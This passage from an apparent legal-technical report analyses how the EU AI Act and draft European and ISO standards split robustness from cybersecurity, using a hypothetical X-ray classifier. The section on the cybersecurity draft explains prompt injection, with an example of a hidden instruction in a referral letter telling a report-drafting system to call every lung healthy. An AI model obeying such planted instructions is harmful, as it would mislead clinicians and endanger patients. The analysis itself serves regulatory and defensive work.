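- Adversarial examples, also called model evasion.
- Confidentiality attacks, such as membership inference.
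- Model flaws.

Of these, only adversarial examples match the worst-case formula for a changed input. A model flaw is not an attack, and it might also count as a fault under paragraph 4.

### The case for dividing robustness by cause

Nolte and colleagues read the robustness duty in paragraph 4 as corresponding to what machine learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and the cybersecurity duty in paragraph 5 as including adversarial robustness. An engineer could easily miss this distinction, because "robustness" in machine learning normally includes resistance to attacks. A team that tested its classifier only against adversarial examples might believe it had addressed the robustness duty when it had produced evidence mainly for the cybersecurity duty.

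The wording supports this reading well. Paragraph 4 uses the word "robustness" and doesn't mention an attacker, while paragraph 5 uses "cybersecurity" and names adversarial examples. The recitals follow the same pattern. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) makes the same division in its table of legal duties, listing errors, faults and inconsistencies under paragraph 4 and adversarial and poisoning attacks under paragraph 5.

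Nolte and colleagues also rely on the Act's drafting history, which gradually separated cybersecurity from robustness. In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission published ethics guidelines that included resilience to attack in a requirement called "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's White Paper on AI kept attacks under a requirement for robustness and accuracy. Its proposal for the Act then named cybersecurity separately in the title of Article 15 and gave it its own paragraph. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, dates the White Paper to February 2020, the proposal to April 2021 and the political compromise on the final law to December 2023.

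The separation was still incomplete in 2021, when recital 50 of the proposal described technical robustness as resilience against both the system's own limitations and malicious actions. Its successor, recital 75, mentions only limitations in the system or its environment. This deletion is stronger evidence of the separation than the new title, because lawmakers removed attackers from the explanation of robustness itself.

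Recital 27, by contrast, restates the 2019 principles and still includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance under technical robustness and safety. Nolte and colleagues treat this as a remnant of the older usage, which seems right because the recital summarises ethical principles and doesn't explain the terms of Article 15. Even so, the sentence mentions robustness "in the case of problems" separately from resilience against such attempts, so it already distinguishes the two within the broad heading.

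More recent texts mostly separate robustness from cybersecurity. In recital 37 of the Omnibus, the European Union lists "poor robustness or accuracy" as one risk of AI systems and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" as another. AESIA finds the Act's robustness requirements in paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 15 and covers cybersecurity in a separate guide. But it also describes cybersecurity as contributing to robustness by protecting the system from adversarial attacks, and it suggests combining several models partly because this can help against evasion.

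The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for both the adversarial and non-adversarial kinds, as computer scientists do. It describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to get round its safeguards, but a footnote limits this passage to adversarial robustness and says that another part of the paper covers the non-adversarial kind.

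Nolte and colleagues better explain which paragraph of Article 15 applies to which cause. Treating their reading as a definition of "robustness" and "cybersecurity" throughout EU law would be risky, especially as the EU's Cybersecurity Act describes cyber threats broadly enough to include accidents.

The separation has a practical effect in Article 42(3), which the Omnibus added. Authorities must treat a high-risk AI system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those cybersecurity requirements. Robustness has no equivalent shortcut, and AI Act Explorer's *Recital 77* expressly leaves the robustness and accuracy requirements in place. A company could therefore satisfy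 its duty on adversarial examples this way and still have to show that its system can cope with noise. The maker of the X-ray classifier cannot use the shortcut because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

### Four places for distribution shift

If paragraph 4 means non-adversarial robustness, it should cover distribution shift, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* groups with noise, as is common. But the paragraph's wording fits noise better than shift. For example, a new X-ray scanner that works perfectly is not an error or a fault. It might be an "inconsistency", because its images don't match those used in training, and it is also one of the "other systems" the classifier interacts with. The phrase "unexpected situations" would fit better, but it appears only in recital 75.

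Other provisions of the Act deal with the same problem at different times:

| Provision | When it applies | What it requires | What to ask about the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data governance | During development | Data that represent the intended patients and setting | Did the datasets include images from this type of scanner? |
| Article 15(1), consistent performance | Throughout the system's life | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that hold up over time | Has the classifier become less accurate since the hospital changed scanners? |
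| Article 15(4), resilience | Throughout the system's life | Measures against errors, faults and inconsistencies, and against feedback loops | Can the program cope with the unfamiliar images, or stop safely? |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | After sale | Collection and analysis of data on performance in use | Did the company notice the drop? |

Article 10 requires datasets to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends people to use it. In the notation for distribution shift, the aim is to make P, the population behind the training data, resemble Q, the population met in use. The European Union changed parts of Article 10 in 2026, chiefly by moving its rules on sensitive personal data elsewhere, but kept these requirements. These requirements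 cannot help with a scanner that did not exist when the company collected its images.

Article 72 covers a Q that changes later. Providers must gather data on performance throughout a system's lifetime and use them to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. A drop in accuracy can be detected only once someone knows the correct diagnoses, which in a hospital may arrive weeks later or never. A change in the images is easier to spot, for example if their average brightness jumps on the day the new scanner comes into use.

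AESIA assigns unexpected kinds of input to post-market monitoring and recommends watching the distribution of the data and changes in how a business uses the system. It also wants feedback channels that separate three sorts of error: misuse by the organisation operating the system, a system too inflexible for that organisation's needs, and a system built on wrong assumptions about the organisation. For the scanner, this would help show whether the hospital or the company had to act. More detailed advice should follow. The European Union has dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

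#### Which duty does the scanner engage?

The answer depends mainly on the company's stated intended purpose. If the instructions cover this type of scanner, and it was already common when the company developed the program, a failure suggests poor training or test data under Article 10, and probably a lack of resilience under Article 15(4).

Now suppose the scanner came out two years later, but the company sells the program for any digital chest X-ray. The datasets may have been representative when the company assembled them. The main questions are whether performance has stayed consistent, as Article 15(1) requires, and whether the company's monitoring detected the change. A company that noticed the drop in performance in the first week and warned its customers would be in a far better position than one that learned of it from a lawsuit, even if the images and missed diagnoses were the same.

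If the instructions exclude the scanner, the hospital bears more of the responsibility. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the instructions and, where they control the input data, to ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The company may still be partly responsible, since X-ray files normally record the scanner's make and model, and the program could check this and reject images from an unsupported machine. That would be a simple version of the safe stop that recital 75 describes for systems operating outside set boundaries.

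All these cases involve distribution shift, but the authority would need different evidence for each: the composition of the datasets, accuracy figures over time, the program's response to unfamiliar images, or monitoring records. For medical devices, another law may govern some of these questions. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to regulated products whose own legislation protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this affects.

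### Is "as resilient as possible" stricter than "resilient"?

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues raise the possibility that this makes robustness the stricter of the two duties. A simple comparison shows how that could work. Let r be the resilience that a system achieves, a the level that is appropriate for its purpose, and m the highest level that anyone could achieve. Read literally, the duties are:

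cybersecurity: r ≥ a

robustness: r = m

Suppose an X-ray program must find 90% of pneumonia cases in low-dose images to reach the appropriate level, and the best available methods would raise this to 95%. A program that finds 91% reaches the appropriate level but is not as resilient as possible. If these figures measured performance under attack instead, 91% would be enough.

The result changes when m is lower than a. No known defence stops every adversarial example, so in some uses even the best available protection may fall short of what is appropriate. A company that had done all it could would then meet a duty to be as resilient "as possible" but not a plain duty to be resilient. The phrase can therefore make a duty harder or easier to meet, depending on how good the available methods are.

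The drafting history doesn't show which effect the lawmakers wanted. The 2021 proposal required systems to be "resilient" in both paragraphs, and negotiators later added "as possible" to the robustness paragraph. They may have wanted to demand more, or only to acknowledge that no system withstands every error. The European Commission omits the phrase in its plain-language summary above the legal text, writing that systems "should be resilient" to errors, but the summary has no legal force.

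Other articles reduce the difference. Article 8(1) requires compliance in light of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This lowers m from what is theoretically achievable to what competent developers know how to do, so a company need not invent a new defence against noise. Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. Under Article 9(4), providers must consider how the requirements affect one another and strike an appropriate balance. This matters where training for robustness lowers accuracy on clean images, because "as resilient as possible" should not be read as requiring a company to give up five points of ordinary accuracy to gain one point on grainy images.

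Article 9(5) also raises the demands on security, because it requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify, whatever the cause, as far as is technically feasible through design and development. A provider that finds a cheap and effective defence against altered X-rays can hardly leave it out on the ground that Article 15(5) only requires systems to be "resilient".

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares the Act with the "reasonably practicable" approach in safety regulation, under which a business must keep reducing a risk until further measures would be out of proportion to the benefit. This is a sensible way to read paragraph 4. A company that could make its program handle noise better, at little cost and with no loss elsewhere, should do so even if the program already performs adequately. The robustness duty may be slightly stricter in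 that respect, because the company must explain why it stopped where it did. The wording gives no reason to expect a fixed gap between the scores authorities demand for noise and for attacks.

### General-purpose models: cybersecurity without robustness

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest of these rules apply to models with systemic risk, those powerful enough to cause serious, large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires their providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Nolte and colleagues note that, unlike Article 15, it does not require robustness.

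The word "cybersecurity" also has a different emphasis here, mostly on who can obtain or control the model. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks of the model, unauthorised releases, theft, unauthorised access and attempts to get round safety measures. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly describes a shift between the two sets of rules, from protecting the model itself to ensuring that a deployed system can resist manipulation.

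Article 55 still covers adversarial robustness to some extent. It requires providers to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, in order to find and reduce systemic risks. People often get round safety measures by writing a prompt that makes the model ignore its restrictions, and such a prompt resembles an adversarial example. Article 55 has no comparable requirement for natural perturbations or distribution shift. If a model gave much worse answers to questions with spelling mistakes, or in a dialect that was rare in its training data, Article 55 would require action only if the weakness amounted to a systemic risk.

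Article 15 applies again when a company builds such a model into a high-risk system. Suppose the maker of the X-ray program adds a general-purpose model that drafts the radiologist's report. The maker must show that the whole system is robust, including a component whose developer had no express duty to make it robust. Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply.

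## How do the European standards in preparation divide the work?

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are dividing the work by the paragraphs of Article 15. One standard will cover robustness under paragraph 4, another cybersecurity under paragraph 5, and a third accuracy. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment in May 2026. Work on a separate robustness standard began in August 2026, and no draft of it appears to be public. For now, the cybersecurity draft is the best guide to how the committee will separate attacks from ordinary failures, although two of its definitions do not distinguish the two clearly.

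### What the Commission ordered

CEN and CENELEC are working to a European Commission order called a standardisation request. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *M/593* dates the original request to 22 May 2023, when lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced it to match the final law. The replacement is numbered M/613, although CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) treats it as an amendment of M/593.

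The request covers ten subjects, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are numbers 6, 7 and 8. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), which it circulated for feedback before adopting M/593, describes the content of each in some detail. The 2025 decision mostly refers to the Act instead:

| Subject | Draft request, December 2022 | Decision of June 2025 |
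|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy, with metrics and levels that providers can declare | Support for Article 15(3); providers must select, declare, measure and validate their metrics and levels |
| Robustness | Sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies; interaction with the environment; feedback loops | All elements of Article 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | Resilience against malicious third parties, including data poisoning, adversarial attacks and attacks on the underlying computer infrastructure | All elements of Article 15(5), taking account of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements |

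The Commission placed adversarial attacks under cybersecurity from the start. Its 2022 wording was imprecise because it gave them as an example of manipulating a trained model, whereas someone who alters the pixels of an X-ray changes only the input. The 2025 decision avoids this problem by relying on Article 15(5), which describes adversarial examples as inputs.

The European Commission treats accuracy most fully. It defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform its task and notes that "statistical accuracy" is only one way to measure it. It also asks for metrics for particular types of system where justified. The robustness section has no similar definition or request for metrics, but under a general rule all the standards should include, where applicable, test methods and criteria that an assessor can verify objectively.

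Neither version mentions noise or distribution shift by name. Noise fits fairly easily under faults and inconsistencies. No single European standard covers distribution shift, which is spread over several subjects, much as it is in the Act. The dataset standard should deal with whether the training images represented the hospital's patients, and the quality management standard with whether the company monitored its X-ray program after sale. The robustness standard should deal with how well the program works with an unfamiliar scanner.

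Paragraph 1 of Article 15, which requires consistent performance over a system's lifetime, also has no standard of its own. The Commission instead made CEN and CENELEC responsible for keeping the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity standards coherent, so that together they meet this requirement.

#### Limits on what each standard can claim

Every harmonised standard must include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they aim to cover. If the standard covers a requirement only in part, the annex must identify what is missing. A clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering what that standard addresses. So if the robustness standard dealt with attacks by referring companies to the cybersecurity standard, it would not cover paragraph 5.

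The European Commission also restricts how standards define terms. A standard may define a term the Act leaves undefined, such as "robustness" or "cybersecurity", but must not contradict the lawmakers' intent. It may build on international texts only if they are compatible with the Act. This could matter for ISO's draft on statistical testing, which counts resistance to adversarial examples as part of in-domain robustness, whereas the Act lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity. If the European robustness standard copied ISO's categories, its drafters would have to reconcile them with the Act. They could still use the draft's test methods without its categories.

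### What the Joint Research Centre expected

In 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, set out its expectations for the standards in a brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The brief describes the robustness standard in more detail than the request does, but its views are not necessarily the Commission's official position.

The JRC wanted general requirements on how providers choose their robustness measures and on the conditions under which they measure, monitor and report the results. It did not expect a full catalogue of robustness techniques or a prescribed measurement for every system. For the X-ray classifier, such a standard might require the company to explain why half the usual radiation dose is the right test for its hospitals, why a pass mark of 90% is enough given the risk to patients, and exactly how it produced the noisy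 images. The standard would not set the dose or the pass mark itself.

For cybersecurity, the JRC expected the standard to require a security risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. Existing information security standards, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family, could cover much of the ordinary computer infrastructure, but poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks needed new text. The standard should set security objectives mainly for the whole system, because defences inside a model may not work perfectly. A hospital archive could, for instance, check a digital signature on each X-ray file and reject any altered file before it reached the classifier, although the classifier itself would be as easy to fool as before.

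Under the brief, a robustness standard would start from the conditions in which the system has to work, and a cybersecurity standard from threats and objectives. The JRC still wanted the two closely coordinated, with cross-references where appropriate. It also warned that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. That rules out ISO's 2021 overview of robustness testing, which sets no requirements.

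### How the robustness text became Part 5

The committee, JTC 21, first planned a single framework for much of the request. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an undated appeal for experts, describes the framework as covering logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The appeal says the committee was "urgently looking" for experts in accuracy and robustness.

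JTC 21 initially divided the framework, numbered 18229, into two parts. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", a project begun on 15 May 2025. According to the abstract, Part 2 will provide high-level requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to particular uses, much as the JRC had recommended.

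Accuracy and robustness, once combined in one text, are now separate projects. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the AI Act standards. By July 2026, ILNAS was listing Part 2 as "Transparency", and its list of major European projects had no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness.

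| Number | Earlier title | Current title |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| prEN 18229-3 | None | Human oversight |
| prEN 18229-4 | None | Accuracy |
| prEN 18229-5 | None | Robustness |

The old titles are still in use, so anyone who looks up "prEN 18229-2" should check the title and date as well as the number. Even the committee's own draft standard on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), refers to Part 1 by its earlier title.

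DIN's entry for Part 5 has no abstract and no draft. According to the short abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for all sectors. It is reasonable to expect something similar in Part 5, but the abstract of the abandoned combined text is weak evidence of what the new text will contain.

Separating accuracy from robustness follows the Commission's list, but the two standards will depend on each other. A tester has to measure performance before measuring how far it drops. Suppose the X-ray classifier gives the right answer for 93% of clean images and 88% of grainy ones:

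performance drop = 93 − 88 = 5 percentage points

Both scores measure accuracy, and only the comparison between them concerns robustness. Subtracting one from the other makes sense only if both use the same metric. If the company took 93% from a test of all patients and 88% from a test of pneumonia patients alone, the difference would be a poor measure of the effect of grain. WG 4, the working group on foundational and societal aspects, is responsible for both the accuracy and robustness parts, which should help keep the methods consistent. Another group, WG 5, is responsible for cybersecurity.

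ILNAS also lists prEN 18281, a European draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, which could be relevant to an X-ray classifier. Its list of major projects includes no equivalent draft on the robustness of these systems.

### What the cybersecurity draft covers

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers high-risk AI systems throughout their life and is intended to support Article 15(5). It deals only with weaknesses specific to AI, and CEN-CENELEC leaves the security of ordinary servers, networks and software to other standards. This makes the scope of prEN 18282 narrower than that of the 2022 draft request, which included attacks on the underlying infrastructure. For example, if a thief uses a stolen hospital password to alter training images, prEN 18282 applies to the poisoning but not to the password theft. It would not apply at all if the thief only deleted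 the image archive, since that is a matter for conventional security.

A company applying the draft first describes the system's circumstances and the assets to protect. It then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The main clause on measures has a section for each of the five vulnerabilities that Article 15(5) names: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft's definitions extend data poisoning to data that the system uses later, while it is running or looking up information. They also extend model poisoning from ready-made components to the model itself and its training process. A confidentiality attack can target the model or its hidden instructions as well as its training data, and a model flaw is a weakness in the model's design, configuration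 or implementation.

A further section covers threats to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The draft defines prompt injection, in which an attacker gives such a system instructions that work against its intended use. The attacker either types them in (direct injection) or hides them in material that the system will read later (indirect injection). For example, if a program drafts radiology reports from patients' files, an attacker could hide an instruction in a referral letter to describe every lung as healthy. Such an attack doesn't need a small change to a normal input, so it fits poorly with the usual formula for adversarial robustness.

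For each of the five vulnerabilities from Article 15(5), the draft has separate subsections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. The tampered X-ray illustrates the differences:

| Kind of measure | What the company might do about tampered X-rays |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Train the classifier on altered images so that small changes are less likely to fool it |
| Detect | Flag images whose pixel patterns look artificial |
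| Respond | Withhold the diagnosis and alert a radiologist |
| Resolve | Find out how the attacker got in, close the gap and correct the affected diagnoses |
| Control | Limit the damage over time, for instance by never letting the classifier discharge a patient without human review |

Only the first of these examples makes the classifier itself more robust, which is consistent with the JRC's advice to set security objectives for the whole system. A company could therefore follow the cybersecurity standard well and still have a classifier that performs badly on altered images, provided its other defences catch them.

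CEN-CENELEC accepts that no measures can remove all risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a company may use an alternative, provided it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Later clauses cover testing and acceptance criteria.

The cybersecurity draft has no normative references, which would make other documents' content part of its requirements. An informative annex has a section on interaction with other standards, and according to the introduction, companies should use the draft together with the other harmonised standards. But the draft does not yet have a binding link to a robustness standard that would settle which one governs a borderline case. It could hardly have one, since the robustness project began three months later.

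### Two definitions that blur the boundary

CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition does not specify who or what caused the perturbation. According to a note to the definition, adversarial attacks rely on carefully crafting or selecting such examples, which implies that the examples can exist without an attack.

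The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, defines adversarial examples without requiring that they be designed to make a model fail. The definition therefore covers both a crafted pixel pattern and a slight natural speck of noise, if either changes the diagnosis. Article 15(5) more narrowly describes adversarial examples as inputs "designed" to make a model fail, and prEN 18282's scope clause repeats that description. ISO's draft on statistical testing also requires the input to be designed for that purpose.

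The draft's definition of model evasion does require an attacker, but it does not require the change to be small. Applying the two definitions to the X-ray classifier gives different results:

| What happens | Adversarial example? | Model evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a tiny crafted pattern, and the diagnosis changes | Yes | Yes |
| Slight grain from a low dose happens to change the diagnosis | Yes | No |
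| Someone covers part of the lung with a large patch | Probably not, because the change is large | Yes |
| Someone searches for an unaltered X-ray that the classifier misreads, and submits it under another name | Only if it differs slightly from an expected image | Probably |
| A new scanner makes every image slightly brighter, and diagnoses change | Arguably | No |

The second and last rows are the problem, because they are ordinary robustness failures. They probably do not fall under the cybersecurity duty, since the draft's measures concern adversarial *attacks* or evasion and Article 15(5) concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties. But a company could record slight natural noise as an adversarial example, file its tests under cybersecurity and wrongly assume that it has dealt with robustness as well. Adding "designed" or "selected" to the definition would remove most of the confusion.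 CEN-CENELEC could still make such a change, because the enquiry draft is open to revision.

A harder problem is that the definition of a model flaw, read strictly, is inconsistent about whether someone must have exploited the weakness. Its main sentence describes a flaw as a weakness that "is exploited" to compromise a system's security, reliability or intended behaviour, but a note says that model flaws exist independently of external attacks and make a system more exposed to threats.

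Suppose seriously ill patients usually have their X-rays taken in bed, with a portable machine that prints a label in the corner of the image. The classifier may learn to associate the label with pneumonia. It will then give false alarms for healthier patients who are X-rayed with the portable machine. Nobody has attacked the classifier, so this looks like a fault under Article 15(4). But anyone who discovers the association can also copy the label onto other images to cause false diagnoses on purpose.

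On the strict reading, the habit becomes a model flaw only when somebody exploits it. That makes little sense in a standard for preventing model flaws, so the note's reading is better. One weakness can therefore fall under both standards before any attack. Retraining the classifier on images without labels might solve both problems, but the company would still need to show compliance with each paragraph. The cybersecurity standard is meant to support only paragraph 5, so following it would give no presumption of conformity for the false alarms.

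The draft also describes the attacker inconsistently. Its introduction refers to "unauthorized" third parties, as Article 15(5) does, but its definition of cybersecurity for AI systems refers to malicious ones, as recital 76 does. The broader wording, "unauthorized", is safer because the standard is supposed to cover the article.

### Where the work stood in December 2026

Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, had legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its adoption date as 12 July 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. A company that follows EN 18286 can show that it has orderly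 processes for developing and monitoring its products, but following the standard creates no presumption that any particular classifier is robust or secure.

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, went to enquiry in May 2026 alongside the cybersecurity text. CEN-CENELEC requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable levels. The process covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights without first sorting them into accidents and attacks, and foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The cybersecurity draft does not create a separate risk management system, and its findings can feed into the general one. The company can therefore compare the dangers from grainy and tampered X-rays in the same risk file and put more effort into whichever is likely to harm more patients.

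| Subject | European text | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun in August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun in August 2026; no draft apparently public |

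The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 gives a publication date of 12 January 2027 but marks the text as unpublished, so the date must be a forecast.

None of the three parts of ISO/IEC 24029 gives a presumption of conformity under the Act. ILNAS lists the series among major international standards but not among the major European ones. Europe may still have adopted some parts, since the sheet names only five of JTC 21's 18 published documents. Even if Europe adopts all three, they cover only neural networks, whereas Article 15 applies to every kind of high-risk AI system. ILNAS also lists a planned technical report, prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, on the overall architecture of the AI Act standards. That report would be a natural place to explain how the robustness and cybersecurity texts fit together.

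#### The deadlines

EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities, according to the Digital Omnibus. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, which is 16 months and two years after the robustness project began. The 2025 standardisation request expires earlier, on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the project began. The Commission has extended the timetable once and may have to do so again.

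A company that lawfully places one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling other units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. An X-ray classifier that went on sale in 2027 could therefore remain on the market after August 2028 without anyone assessing it against the robustness standard. This gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, including some that would make their systems more robust.

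#### The Ombudsman's request

People outside JTC 21 can find out little about why it separated accuracy from robustness, or how it plans to divide borderline cases. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, that the Commission was not doing enough to make the work transparent, inclusive and accountable. The organisation objected that the public could not see the agendas and minutes of JTC 21 and its working groups, or find out who belonged to the committee.

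The European Ombudsman noted during the inquiry that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The court had not decided whether that interest extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. These records could matter a lot for the robustness standard, because a decision to leave out a type of failure might not be visible in the finished text.

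The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more open procedures and made several suggestions. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

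## Which kinds of robustness get measurable criteria?

A text on robustness can supply a quantity to measure, a procedure for measuring it, and a pass mark. For the X-ray classifier, the quantity might be how much its accuracy drops when images become grainy. The procedure would specify which images to use, how to add the grain and how to count mistakes, because otherwise two testers could get different figures for the same classifier. The pass mark would set the largest acceptable drop, such as 5 percentage points, so that testers can judge whether a figure is good enough.

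The ISO/IEC texts define a measurable quantity for each of the three kinds of robustness. Their test procedures are most detailed for natural perturbations and very brief for attacks, and they let the organisation doing the testing set the pass thresholds. Most of the detail is in DIS 24029-3, the draft on statistical testing. The European robustness standard is still too early in development to add anything.

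According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the overview numbered 24029-1, it is not enough to require that a network be robust to inputs unlike its training data. The same network could meet that goal completely or not at all, depending on the inputs, so the goal is useless to a tester. The overview defines a statistically tested robustness property more narrowly, as one or more thresholds on a set of metrics that must be met on some test data.

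### Five ways to measure robustness

ISO describes five approaches in the draft. Three of them end in a verdict, while separability and curvature only help to compare models.

| Approach | What the tester calculates | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference between scores in normal and abnormal conditions | Robust if the drop is below the threshold |
| Targeted tests | The share of tests that the system fails | Robust if the failure rate is below the threshold |
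| Statistical reliability engineering | The estimated probability that the system violates a robustness property | Robust if the probability is below a critical value |
| Separability | The estimated smallest change that could alter the answer | None; comparison between models |
| Curvature | How sharply the network's outputs bend | None; comparison between models |

#### Performance drop

The tester runs the same evaluation in normal and abnormal conditions, and the system is robust if its score drops by less than a threshold t. ISO considers this especially useful for OOD robustness, but also applies it to noise and adversarial examples. The decision rule compares "in-domain" with "out-of-domain" data, which doesn't fit noise because the draft gives noise as an example of an in-domain condition. The same paragraph also describes the conditions as expected and unexpected, and the rule works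 for noise if testers use those terms instead.

The score can be any metric that suits the task. For image systems, the European draft prEN 18281 describes nearly 40 evaluation methods, including accuracy and recall (the share of real cases that a system finds). CEN-CENELEC presents them as measurements at one point in time that can be used in a robustness assessment but do not guarantee stable performance on their own.

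A smaller drop in accuracy does not always mean better performance. Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 94% to 81% at a new hospital, while another's falls from 84% to 80%. The second loses only 4 points rather than 13, but it makes more errors at the new hospital. A sensible test plan needs a minimum score as well as a maximum drop, and ISO's rule covers only the drop.

#### Targeted tests

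Developers can write tests for a disturbance and count the failures when they understand it well enough to imitate it. ISO takes its examples from CheckList, a method for testing language systems. A tester might swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add random web addresses to social media posts, and check that the output stays the same. Another test adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that an opinion-detection program's confidence that the text is positive does not fall.

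The tester can run such tests without knowing the correct answers, because they only compare the system's outputs before and after the change. A company could test a classifier by adding simulated grain to 10,000 X-rays, without paying doctors to diagnose any of them. But a classifier that called every patient healthy would pass every such test.

#### Probability of violation

Some failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find. Statistical reliability engineering estimates their probability. With the earlier notation, where N is the noise model, f the classifier and y the correct diagnosis, the quantity for one image x could be:

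p = probability that f(x + δ) ≠ y, for random δ drawn from N

The tester sets a critical probability in advance, and the system is robust if p, the probability that a random change causes a failure, is below it. With plain sampling, if n random changes produce no failure, p could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000, the tester would therefore need about 300,000 runs without a failure, for a single image.

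One remedy in the draft is multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into steps that are less rare. Suppose that one random change in ten brings the classifier's confidence in the right diagnosis below 90%, that one in ten of those brings it below 80%, and so on for five steps, the last of which is a wrong answer. The estimate is then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

The tester can estimate each step from a modest number of runs. ISO warns that, unlike a proof, these methods give no guarantee, although they can produce counterexamples.

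The same clause suggests measuring a network's uncertainty. Shannon entropy is high when a classifier spreads its probabilities over several diagnoses and low when it gives most of the probability to one. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the calculation many times, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and records how much the answer varies. ISO treats low entropy as a sign of robustness, but it is only weak evidence, because a classifier that gives 99% probability to the wrong diagnosis also has low entropy.

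#### Measures for comparing models

The separability approach estimates how large a change has to be before it can alter the answer. Let m be the gap between the classifier's score for its chosen diagnosis and its score for the runner-up. Let K be the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink near the image. Then:

smallest change that could alter the answer ≥ m / K

With m = 0.6 and K = 30, no change smaller than 0.02 can alter the answer. But the draft's method estimates K from a sample, using extreme value statistics. If the sample misses the steepest spot and K is really 60, the safe distance is only 0.01. ISO therefore recommends using such methods to compare models rather than to assess a single model in absolute terms.

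Curvature analysis has the same restriction. It assumes that real X-rays form a fairly smooth surface within the enormous space of possible images. If a network's outputs also form a simple surface, small changes to the input should affect them less. A company could use the analysis to choose between two designs, but not to show that either is robust enough to sell.

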